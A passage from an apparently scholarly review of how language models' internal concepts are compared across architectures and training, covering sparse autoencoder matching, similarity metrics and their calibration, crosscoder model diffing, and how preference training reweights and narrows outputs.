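J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match in Pythia had a Jaccard similarity above 0.35. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 52 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 52/148, or about 0.35. So a pair can count as aligned even when each feature is inactive on nearly half of the tokens where the other is active.

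The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores, which ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. With a threshold of 0.42, no feature would have counted as aligned. They acknowledge that they have no baseline for chance. The score expected by chance depends heavily on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 0.4% of tokens would score about 0.002, so 0.35 would be far above chance. If each were active on 52% of tokens, they would score 0.35 by chance.

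Three of the 12,288 Mamba features fell below the threshold. One of these responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and fragments of capitalised foreign words, while its closest counterpart in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. But a smaller autoencoder dictionary can also force unrelated patterns into one feature, and Mamba's was smaller than Pythia's, which had 32,768 features, so this pair alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

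The 5% figure is harder to interpret. It appears in one sentence of an appendix, without a rule for deciding when a feature transfers. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small. They describe GPT-2 Small as trained on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the models differed in training text as well as architecture. Their autoencoder also compressed each vector from 768 numbers to 230, instead of expanding it into a large dictionary. They say it summarizes the main variation rather than isolating individual concepts.

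Different criteria could easily produce such different percentages. In the same appendix, Mohan and colleagues report that the two models have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in function. Without a definition of transfer, nobody can calculate how much of the gap between the percentages comes from the criteria. Neither percentage reliably estimates the effect of architecture, because neither study measured how well two models with the same architecture would match. Wang and colleagues did measure this, so their comparison is much more informative.

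Mohan and colleagues offer some evidence that the two networks use their representations differently. They disrupted selected parts of each model and measured its perplexity on nine kinds of fact. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely answers a model is choosing between. Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine kinds, for example from 40 to 231 for capitals, while GPT-2's rose for only two. The researchers conclude that Mamba concentrates its factual knowledge in fewer, overlapping parts. However, GPT-2 had higher perplexity on all nine before the disruption, so it may have had less knowledge to lose.

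### Mismatch from the autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. Both were trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each feature and another for adding it back into the reconstruction. They paired off the features of the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two features was at least 0.7 for both directions.

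In Pythia-160M, autoencoders with about 33,000 features each had 42% of their features in common, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

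Comparing two architectures this way could therefore find no counterpart for most features even if the architectures made no difference. The size of the problem depends on the type of autoencoder. The low figures come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at each token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older type, which penalises total activity. Wang and colleagues used this older type.

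Unmatched features may still describe something that both autoencoders have captured. Suppose that part of a model's activations lies in a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three directions 120° apart, and another with the same three directions turned by 60°. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane, but every feature would count as unmatched because no direction in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the second.

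Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable features differed between runs, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time.

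The effect also appeared in artificial data with 32 dimensions. The data combined 80 features pointing in unrelated directions with 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not cause all the instability in GPT-2.

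The stable features also contributed more to GPT-2's predictions. Removing some of them from the reconstruction damaged the predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, so the unstable features more often tracked fragments of words. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

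An unmatched feature is therefore weak evidence that one architecture lacks a concept. Researchers could compare whole subspaces, or restrict the comparison to features that reappear across seeds in at least one of the models. The two Mamba studies from 2026 did neither.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature can look meaningful even when training did not produce it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They had a large language model describe each feature and use the description to judge which marked tokens the feature responds to. A feature gets a high score if the description leads to correct judgements.

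In Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, trained and random networks scored similarly, but in the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably lower. When the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, scores fell to near chance, so the test can detect when there is no pattern to describe.

Autoencoders can probably find features in random networks because even these networks carry information about their input. If the token "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

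Many of the closest matches between Mamba and Pythia are between features that respond to a single token. These are weaker evidence of shared learning, because two untrained networks with the same tokenizer might also have matching features for commas. Wang and colleagues did not include random networks among their baselines, so we don't know how many of the matches depend on training. The more complex features are better evidence of shared learning, even though their correlations are lower.

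A feature's stability across seeds is a better guide to whether it reflects something the model learned than how well the feature can be described. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained, randomly initialised GPT-2, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, but the features' descriptions could still score highly.

### Width and rare concepts

The width of a network's vectors is also part of its architecture. A layer with 768 entries can have at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model can use far more features than that. Some features therefore have to share dimensions, which is called superposition.

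Features can share a dimension with little error when they are rarely active. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, A and B, and represents A as +1 and B as −1. It can read both correctly unless they occur together and cancel out. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, they coincide on one token in 10,000. Missing both gives a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.0002. Storing only A and always treating B as absent gives an average error of 0.01, 50 times as much. If each were active on 90% of tokens, they would coincide on 81% of tokens, and the average error from sharing would be 1.62. Storing only A and always treating B as present would reduce the error to 0.1.

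As more features share the space, their directions begin to overlap, and each active feature causes faint false readings of others. Suppose A is active on 1% of tokens and causes a false reading of 0.3 for a third feature, C. The average squared error is 0.01 × 0.3², or 0.0009. If C is also active on 1% of tokens, representing it avoids an error of 0.01, which is more than the error A causes. If C is active on only one token in 100,000, representing it avoids an error of just 0.00001, and the network does better without it unless it can filter out the faint readings. Because the benefit of representing C shrinks as C becomes rarer, while the error from A does not, a narrow network tends to lose rare features first. A rare feature can still survive if it greatly improves the prediction whenever it occurs.

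Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2022 with tiny networks that had to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active, but stored more features than they had dimensions when features were rarely active.

The effect of width is harder to test in real language models, because larger models usually differ in other ways too. For example, DeepSeek-V3 may succeed at finding remainders after division by 7 because it is larger or because it was trained for longer. Mohan and colleagues report that 78% of features persist across Mamba models of different sizes and that the larger models have 14% more features. The same questions about matching apply to these counts as to their 5% figure.

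A rise in interpretability scores with size isn't good evidence either, since Heap and colleagues found the same rise in random networks. Unstable features are also active less often, so a rare feature that seems to be missing from a narrow network may be missing only from one autoencoder's dictionary. A more direct test would be to train the same architecture at several widths on the same text, then use linear probes to look for concepts whose frequency in the text is known.

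## Comparing released models that differ in many ways

Two released models usually differ in architecture, training text and post-training. If their concepts are still similar, the cause is probably something the models share, but if their concepts differ, any of these differences could be the cause.

### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare two models' activations by running the same texts through both and checking whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Comparing the activations entry by entry would be pointless, because the fifth entry in one model has no particular relation to the fifth entry in another.

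Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry. For each model, we subtract the average activation vector and then compute the dot product of every pair of texts. With n texts, this gives an n × n table for each model, K and K′, whatever the length of its vectors. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ K′_ij²),

where each sum covers all the entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating one model's vectors doesn't change it, but stretching them in one direction does.

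Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each text, we list the k closest texts in each model and find the fraction that appears in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all texts.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three models place nine months at these positions on a line:

| Months | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, February, March | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 1 |
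| May, June, July | 100, 101, 103 | 200, 201, 203 | 100, 103, 101 |
| September, October, November | 200, 201, 203 | 100, 101, 103 | 200, 203, 201 |

Every month has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so with k = 1 their overlap is 1. But two of the groups have swapped places in B, so CKA is only 0.25. (For points on a line, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.) In C, the groups are where they were in A, but the months within them are in a different order. No month has the same nearest neighbour as in A, so the overlap is 0, while CKA is above 0.99.

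### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations of different networks are converging. It hypothesizes that they are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

Their most striking evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models. They ran 1,024 images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then measured the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours and those of its caption. For each pair of models, they used the layer from each that together gave the most overlap. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

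If this result holds up, it is important evidence about what shapes a model's concepts. If a model trained only on images arranges scenes such as beaches and ski slopes as a language model does, the likely cause is regularities in the world that both photographs and text record. This reasoning is weaker for vision models such as CLIP, which also learned from captions. If the explanation is right, different architectures and different training text would lead to much the same arrangement, as long as the text described the same world.

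The agreement is small in absolute terms, though. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured it on another collection of captioned images. With 256 images, the median overlap between vision and language models was 0.091, or about one shared neighbour in ten, compared with 0.039 by chance. With 16,384 images, the overlap fell to 0.0085, compared with 0.0006 by chance.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found a similar collapse in overlap when the test grew from 1,024 image–caption pairs to a million, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues point out that the collapse is at least partly due to scale. The ten nearest images in a larger collection are much more alike, so the test requires finer distinctions. When they increased k, the number of nearest images compared, in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap stayed roughly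 stable.

The results also include a baseline from four pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. The overlap within these pairs was almost the same at every collection size. Two models with the same architecture and training text can therefore agree on fine distinctions as well as coarse ones, whereas vision and language models agree mostly on coarse ones.

### Calibrating the scores against chance

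*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

One reason is width. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the largest entries in each table of dot products are those of each text with itself. These entries are in the same positions for any two models, which raises CKA. For 1,024 texts and two unrelated sets of random vectors, the expected CKA is about 0.5 with 1,024 entries per vector and about 0.8 with 4,096. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. Mutual nearest neighbours almost entirely avoids this problem because its chance level for k neighbours among n texts is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for ten neighbours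 among 1,024 texts.

Depth is another reason, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the best score from a larger set tends to be higher. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. Pythia's features similarly had more candidate matches in the deeper Mamba.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores due to chance. With τ as the threshold that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

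(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, which rotates one set of points to fit the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours also differed across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which points are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

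*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two differences, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper also tests a global measure that ignores exact distances, the overlap between models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration, but the trend flattened as the measure required the lengths of the shared links to agree more closely.

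The tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict in nearly all pairs of models, but showed no clear trend with model size.

### When calibration removes a real trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues also challenged the calibration itself. The shuffled search picks out whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these may not be the layers where the models are really similar. Suppose we compare a vision model with a smaller and a larger language model, using two layers of each:

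| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, observed score | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Layer 10, chance threshold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 20, observed score | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Layer 20, chance threshold | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated score at layer 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Calibrated best score | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The best observed score comes from layer 10, but layer 20 mainly determines the threshold for the best score. The larger model is more similar to the vision model at layer 10 by every measure, yet its calibrated best score is lower.

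Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, the one family where the observed scores grew faster than the chance threshold. When the researchers calibrated CKA at a fixed layer in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

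This makes global convergence an open question again. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. The original procedure clips extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. More worryingly, when Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed for both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. So even the trend in shared neighbourhoods, which both sides accept, can depend on how researchers prepare the activations.

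Some of the geometry may depend on the training setup rather than on data or architecture. The theory of equal predictions implies that a network can stretch its final vectors without changing its outputs. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks to compress and reconstruct their input. With plain gradient descent, none of the pairs reached a CKA of 0.99, however much data they had. With weight decay, a common rule that keeps weights small, the pairs reliably reached that level when trained on about 4,000 examples or more.

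A high score also wouldn't show what the representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from philosophy. If a state usually occurs when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in bad light, correlation alone can't show whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. They argue that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To say what the structures represent, researchers would have to find out how later parts of the network use them.

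### Untrained networks are more alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. The overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher in the random networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

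Chance would give a neighbour score below 0.01 here, so width can't explain an overlap of 0.592. The random networks do arrange the problems alike, probably because they carry over information about their input, as random networks did in the experiments of Heap and colleagues, so that problems with similar wording or format stay similar. Shuffling the texts, as Gröger and colleagues do, wouldn't correct for this, because it also destroys the similarity that comes from the input, so a comparison with random networks is needed as well.

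Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes models less similar. The first part is plausible, but all the models were Transformers, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a different kind of network. It shows that models can get a high similarity score without learning, but it doesn't show that architecture determines which concepts a trained model has. The models' shared input could contribute as much to the similarity as their shared architecture.

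Trained networks could have more concepts in common than random ones, even though the score is lower after training. Random networks might represent a few superficial properties, such as length and format, in almost the same way. Trained networks represent many more distinctions, and could share hundreds of them while differing on enough others to lower the average.

Similarity also differs greatly between layers, which the average does not show. Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. The models had a CKA of 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. If training makes models less similar, it does so mainly in the layers that prepare the output.

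Pairs of models had more similar activations, as measured by CKA, on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906). A probe fitted to one model's activations could predict with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. These results are weak evidence that the models share a concept of correctness, and weaker evidence that they use it.

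### Which ingredients predict human-like judgements

Studdiford and colleagues scored 77 models against people, rather than against each other, and looked at which model characteristics went with a good match. Each model answered about 35,000 questions on 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. From each model's answers, they built a 30-dimensional map that placed similar objects close together. They compared this map with one built from 4.7 million judgements by more than 12,000 people, and scored the model by the share of the variation in the human map that its map explained.

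| Ingredient | Relation to the match with people |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher match, t = 5.11 |
| Length of the activation vectors | r = 0.54 |
| Attention heads per layer | r = 0.52 |
| Number of weights | r = 0.45 |
| Width of the MLPs | r = 0.40 |
| Maximum length of text | r = 0.35 |
| Amount of training data | r = 0.33 |
| Training on images as well as text | no effect, t = 0.34 |

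Here t is the difference between models with and without the ingredient, divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and r is a correlation. An r of 0.33 means that the amount of data, considered alone, accounts for about 11% of the variation between models.

Properties such as width and the amount of training data tend to vary together across released models. Suppose that every wide model had been trained on ten trillion tokens and every narrow one on one trillion. If the wide models matched people better, the cause could be the width, the data or some combination of the two, and no statistical method could distinguish between these explanations. To separate the effects, we would need wide models trained on little data and narrow models trained on a lot, which developers have little reason to build.

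Studdiford and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap between their ingredients, so they could use a regression to estimate each one's effect while holding the others constant. Instruction tuning remained the strongest predictor. Longer activation vectors and wider MLPs still predicted a better match, but the number of weights and the amount of data no longer had a reliable effect of their own. More attention heads now predicted a worse match. Training on images did too, but this effect was only just significant, and few of the models had such training. The main results for instruction tuning and attention heads also held for a set of emotion words.

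If a coefficient changes sign when other ingredients are added to the regression, that is a reason not to interpret any of the coefficients causally. The result for maximum text length is another reason. A longer maximum still predicted a better match in the regression, although each question was only a sentence long. The researchers suggest that this is because models that accept long texts probably also had more elaborate post-training. A regression also can't adjust for undocumented ingredients, such as the composition of the training text.

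Instruction tuning had a strong effect, but the maps can't show whether it changed the arrangement of the concepts or only their use, because they come from the models' answers rather than their activations. A base model might arrange animals and instruments just as people do, but respond badly to an instruction to name the more similar object. The researchers checked the maps against held-out answers, which guards against pure noise, but the base model may still have been doing a different task.

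In the same study, FastText, an older word-embedding method, matched people's similarity judgments well despite being far smaller than the language models. Some open models also matched people better than the far more capable GPT-5.4. Word statistics alone seem to capture much of what people judge similar.

### Features found in one model but not another

Similarity scores don't identify the concepts on which two models differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) looked for such concepts in two pairs of released models. The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training a Qwen base model.

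An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second, and shared features. A feature reserved for Llama can't help reconstruct Qwen's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared. They trained this version on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal parts web text and chat conversations. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives.

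Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, but a few did. Qwen and the DeepSeek model each had a feature that tracked alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Qwen also had narrower ones concerning Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one for refusing requests on copyright grounds and another for identifying itself as ChatGPT.

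The researchers tested these features by steering. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the Communist Party feature, it produced something like propaganda, and when they suppressed the feature, it gave a more truthful answer. Another language model rated how closely Qwen's answers to 30 prompts followed the party's positions. The ratings changed with the feature's strength, while Llama's ratings barely changed in the same test. When the researchers strengthened the copyright feature in GPT-OSS, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up, so the feature controls the refusal and not the memory of the text.

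To check that the features were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to transfer each feature to the other model, then compared its effects in the two models. All of these political, identity and copyright features received the highest possible score for exclusivity. The other model therefore has no direct linear counterpart to each feature, but it may still have the concept. For example, Llama presumably represents the Communist Party's positions in some form, since it can discuss them.

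The search was only partly reproducible. Five runs on Llama and Qwen varied the random seed and the number of reserved features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three.

Architecture probably didn't produce features this specific, because the number of layers and the width of the vectors have no connection to topics like Taiwan. It is much harder to tell whether the features came from training data or human feedback. Qwen's political feature could come from Chinese text that already follows the official line, from example answers written to avoid sensitive subjects, or from raters who preferred such answers. The feature also appears in the DeepSeek model, which might suggest that it came from pretraining, since both models descend from Qwen base models, but DeepSeek's further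 training could have produced a similar feature independently. The copyright refusal seems more likely to come from post-training, because base models mostly continue a text instead of refusing, although web pages also contain refusals.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from, and they couldn't have found out with their design. A first step would be to look for each feature in the corresponding base model. If the Communist Party direction already existed there and had the same effect, feedback could not have created it, though it could have strengthened it. But Jiralerspong and Bricken had difficulty in their early attempts to compare base models with tuned versions, so the crosscoder may not be the best tool for this test.

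## What preference feedback can change, and how it narrows conceptual variety

Jiralerspong and Bricken could not tell whether Qwen's political feature came from pretraining or from later training. We can narrow the question a little by deriving the exact effect that ideal preference training would have on a model's answers.

### The reweighting formula

In RLHF, a language model trains to earn a high reward while staying close to the model it started from. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

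Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the starting one, computed over whole answers instead of single tokens, and β sets its weight.

To find the best p, define q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the p₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes

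β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum is the KL divergence between p and q, which is smallest when p equals q. The best choice is therefore

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a starting model responds to "Which month comes after March?" with an answer 10% of the time and with more quiz questions 90% of the time. If an answer gets a reward of 2, more questions get 0, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(4), or about 55, which raises its probability to 86%.

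The formula only rescales probabilities that the starting model already assigned, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give every string some probability, so the limit is less strict in practice. But an answer that starts at one in a trillion needs a reward advantage of about 28β to become a trillion times more likely. RLHF also scores only answers sampled from the model, so it would probably never score this one.

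The formula describes outputs, not activations, and reweighting the outputs can require a new internal concept. Suppose raters preferred answers whose number of letters is a multiple of seven. The starting model already produces such answers by chance, and the formula just makes them more probable. But to produce them reliably, the network would have to count letters, which it may never have done before.

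The result also assumes that training uses the KL penalty and reaches the exact optimum. Some developers drop the penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, an open family of models, has none. Real training also stops before the optimum and uses only a sample of possible answers. The starting model has usually had instruction tuning, so p₀ isn't exactly what pretraining produced.

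### Typicality bias

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so it gives no reason for feedback to narrow the choice between equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that narrowing happens because raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure familiarity by the starting model's own log-probability:

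r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three equally good jokes about coffee. If α/β is 1, training squares these to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

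| | Starting model | α/β = 1 | α/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Joke B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Joke C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness, but raters tended to find the one with the higher probability per token more helpful. When an answer's advantage in log-probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some of this effect could come from real differences in quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

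The fitted α, about 0.6, can't be used directly in the formula either, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the corresponding α is about 0.006. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is 1.06, far below the 2 in the example. The ratings are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't establish that it causes most of the narrowing.

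A second test used five base models and four collections of preferences. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but the answers in a pair could differ in quality. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the collections, and AI judges may have a similar bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from their own model family, and that adjusting for how probable the judge found each answer reduced this effect by 61%.

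### When raters disagree

Preference training can also narrow a model's answers without any typicality bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives both the same probability. In the standard reward model, the odds that a rater prefers A are exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and A's probability rises to 98%.

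Giving each rater a separate reward function might preserve the differences between raters, but only if those differences are consistent. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large collections of human preferences. The rater-specific terms predicted new choices no better than a single direction shared by everyone. The method did recover individual preferences that the researchers planted in the data, so strong differences of that kind are probably absent from the real data. Weaker differences, or ones the method can't represent, may still exist.

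### Comparing variety in people and models

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used two sets of human data to study whether feedback reduces variety in concepts. The first covers 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Participants chose the colour they most associated with each word from 88 options, and later chose again.

The repeated choice separates uncertainty within a person from differences between people. For each word, let W be the perceptual distance between one person's two choices, and B the average distance between different people's choices. The measure of conceptual diversity is the average of

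|W − B| / √2.

If one person's choices are typically 10 apart and different people's choices are 40 apart, the result is about 21. If both distances are 40, the result is 0, because everyone seems to draw from the same wide range of colours. The answers vary equally in both cases, but only the first suggests that people associate the word with different colours. The human average was 15.8.

The second set, which Martí and others published in 2023, contains judgements such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Using a clustering method, they estimated the probability that participants had more than one concept for a given word as 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. People therefore seem to differ even in their concepts of common animals.

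Murthy and colleagues then simulated populations with ten models of 7 billion weights each. In one method, they gave every simulated person a different prompt with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Other prompts used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, or the same sentences with their words scrambled. In the second method, they raised the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the model computes probabilities. Raising it makes unlikely answers more probable.

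No model matched human diversity on the colour task. Models trained with preference feedback, which the researchers call aligned, generally had similar or lower diversity than their counterparts without it, except for the Gemma models when the temperature varied. On average, alignment lowered the diversity measure by about 0.5. This is small compared with the human value of 15.8, so most of the gap between models and people must have other causes.

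On the similarity task, a few models without preference feedback reached the human level. Alignment lowered the estimated probability that more than one concept was present by about 0.08 on average, again except in Gemma. People showed more diversity for politicians than for animals, but the models generally didn't. Murthy and colleagues suggest that alignment may target political topics in particular, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because they report it for the models in general.

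Two simulated people agreed on a similarity judgement about as often as two real people did, or less often, but their disagreements rarely formed consistent groups. Unrelated and scrambled sentences increased diversity more than the personal descriptions did. Much of the variation therefore looks like noise rather than differences between people with their own concepts.

### How well the comparison isolates feedback

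Both models in each pair came from the same base model, so architecture and pretraining text can't explain the difference between them. In most pairs, both models had also been instruction-tuned, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of preference feedback than comparing a base model with its chat version.

However, some models gave too many invalid answers to use, which removed several comparisons:

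| Without preference feedback | With preference feedback | Source of feedback | Usable for colours | Usable for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Starling | AI | yes | yes |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI | yes | yes |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI | yes | yes |
| Tulu | Tulu-DPO | AI | no | yes |
| Llama | Llama-Chat | people | no | no |

The only pair with human feedback was dropped from both tasks, so every direct comparison concerns feedback from AI. Some pairs also differ in more than feedback. For example, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral were trained separately from the same base model, on different instruction data. Openchat had already been trained with a form of reinforcement learning, so its label as non-aligned is doubtful.

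### Which stage narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 saved after each stage of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

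| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |

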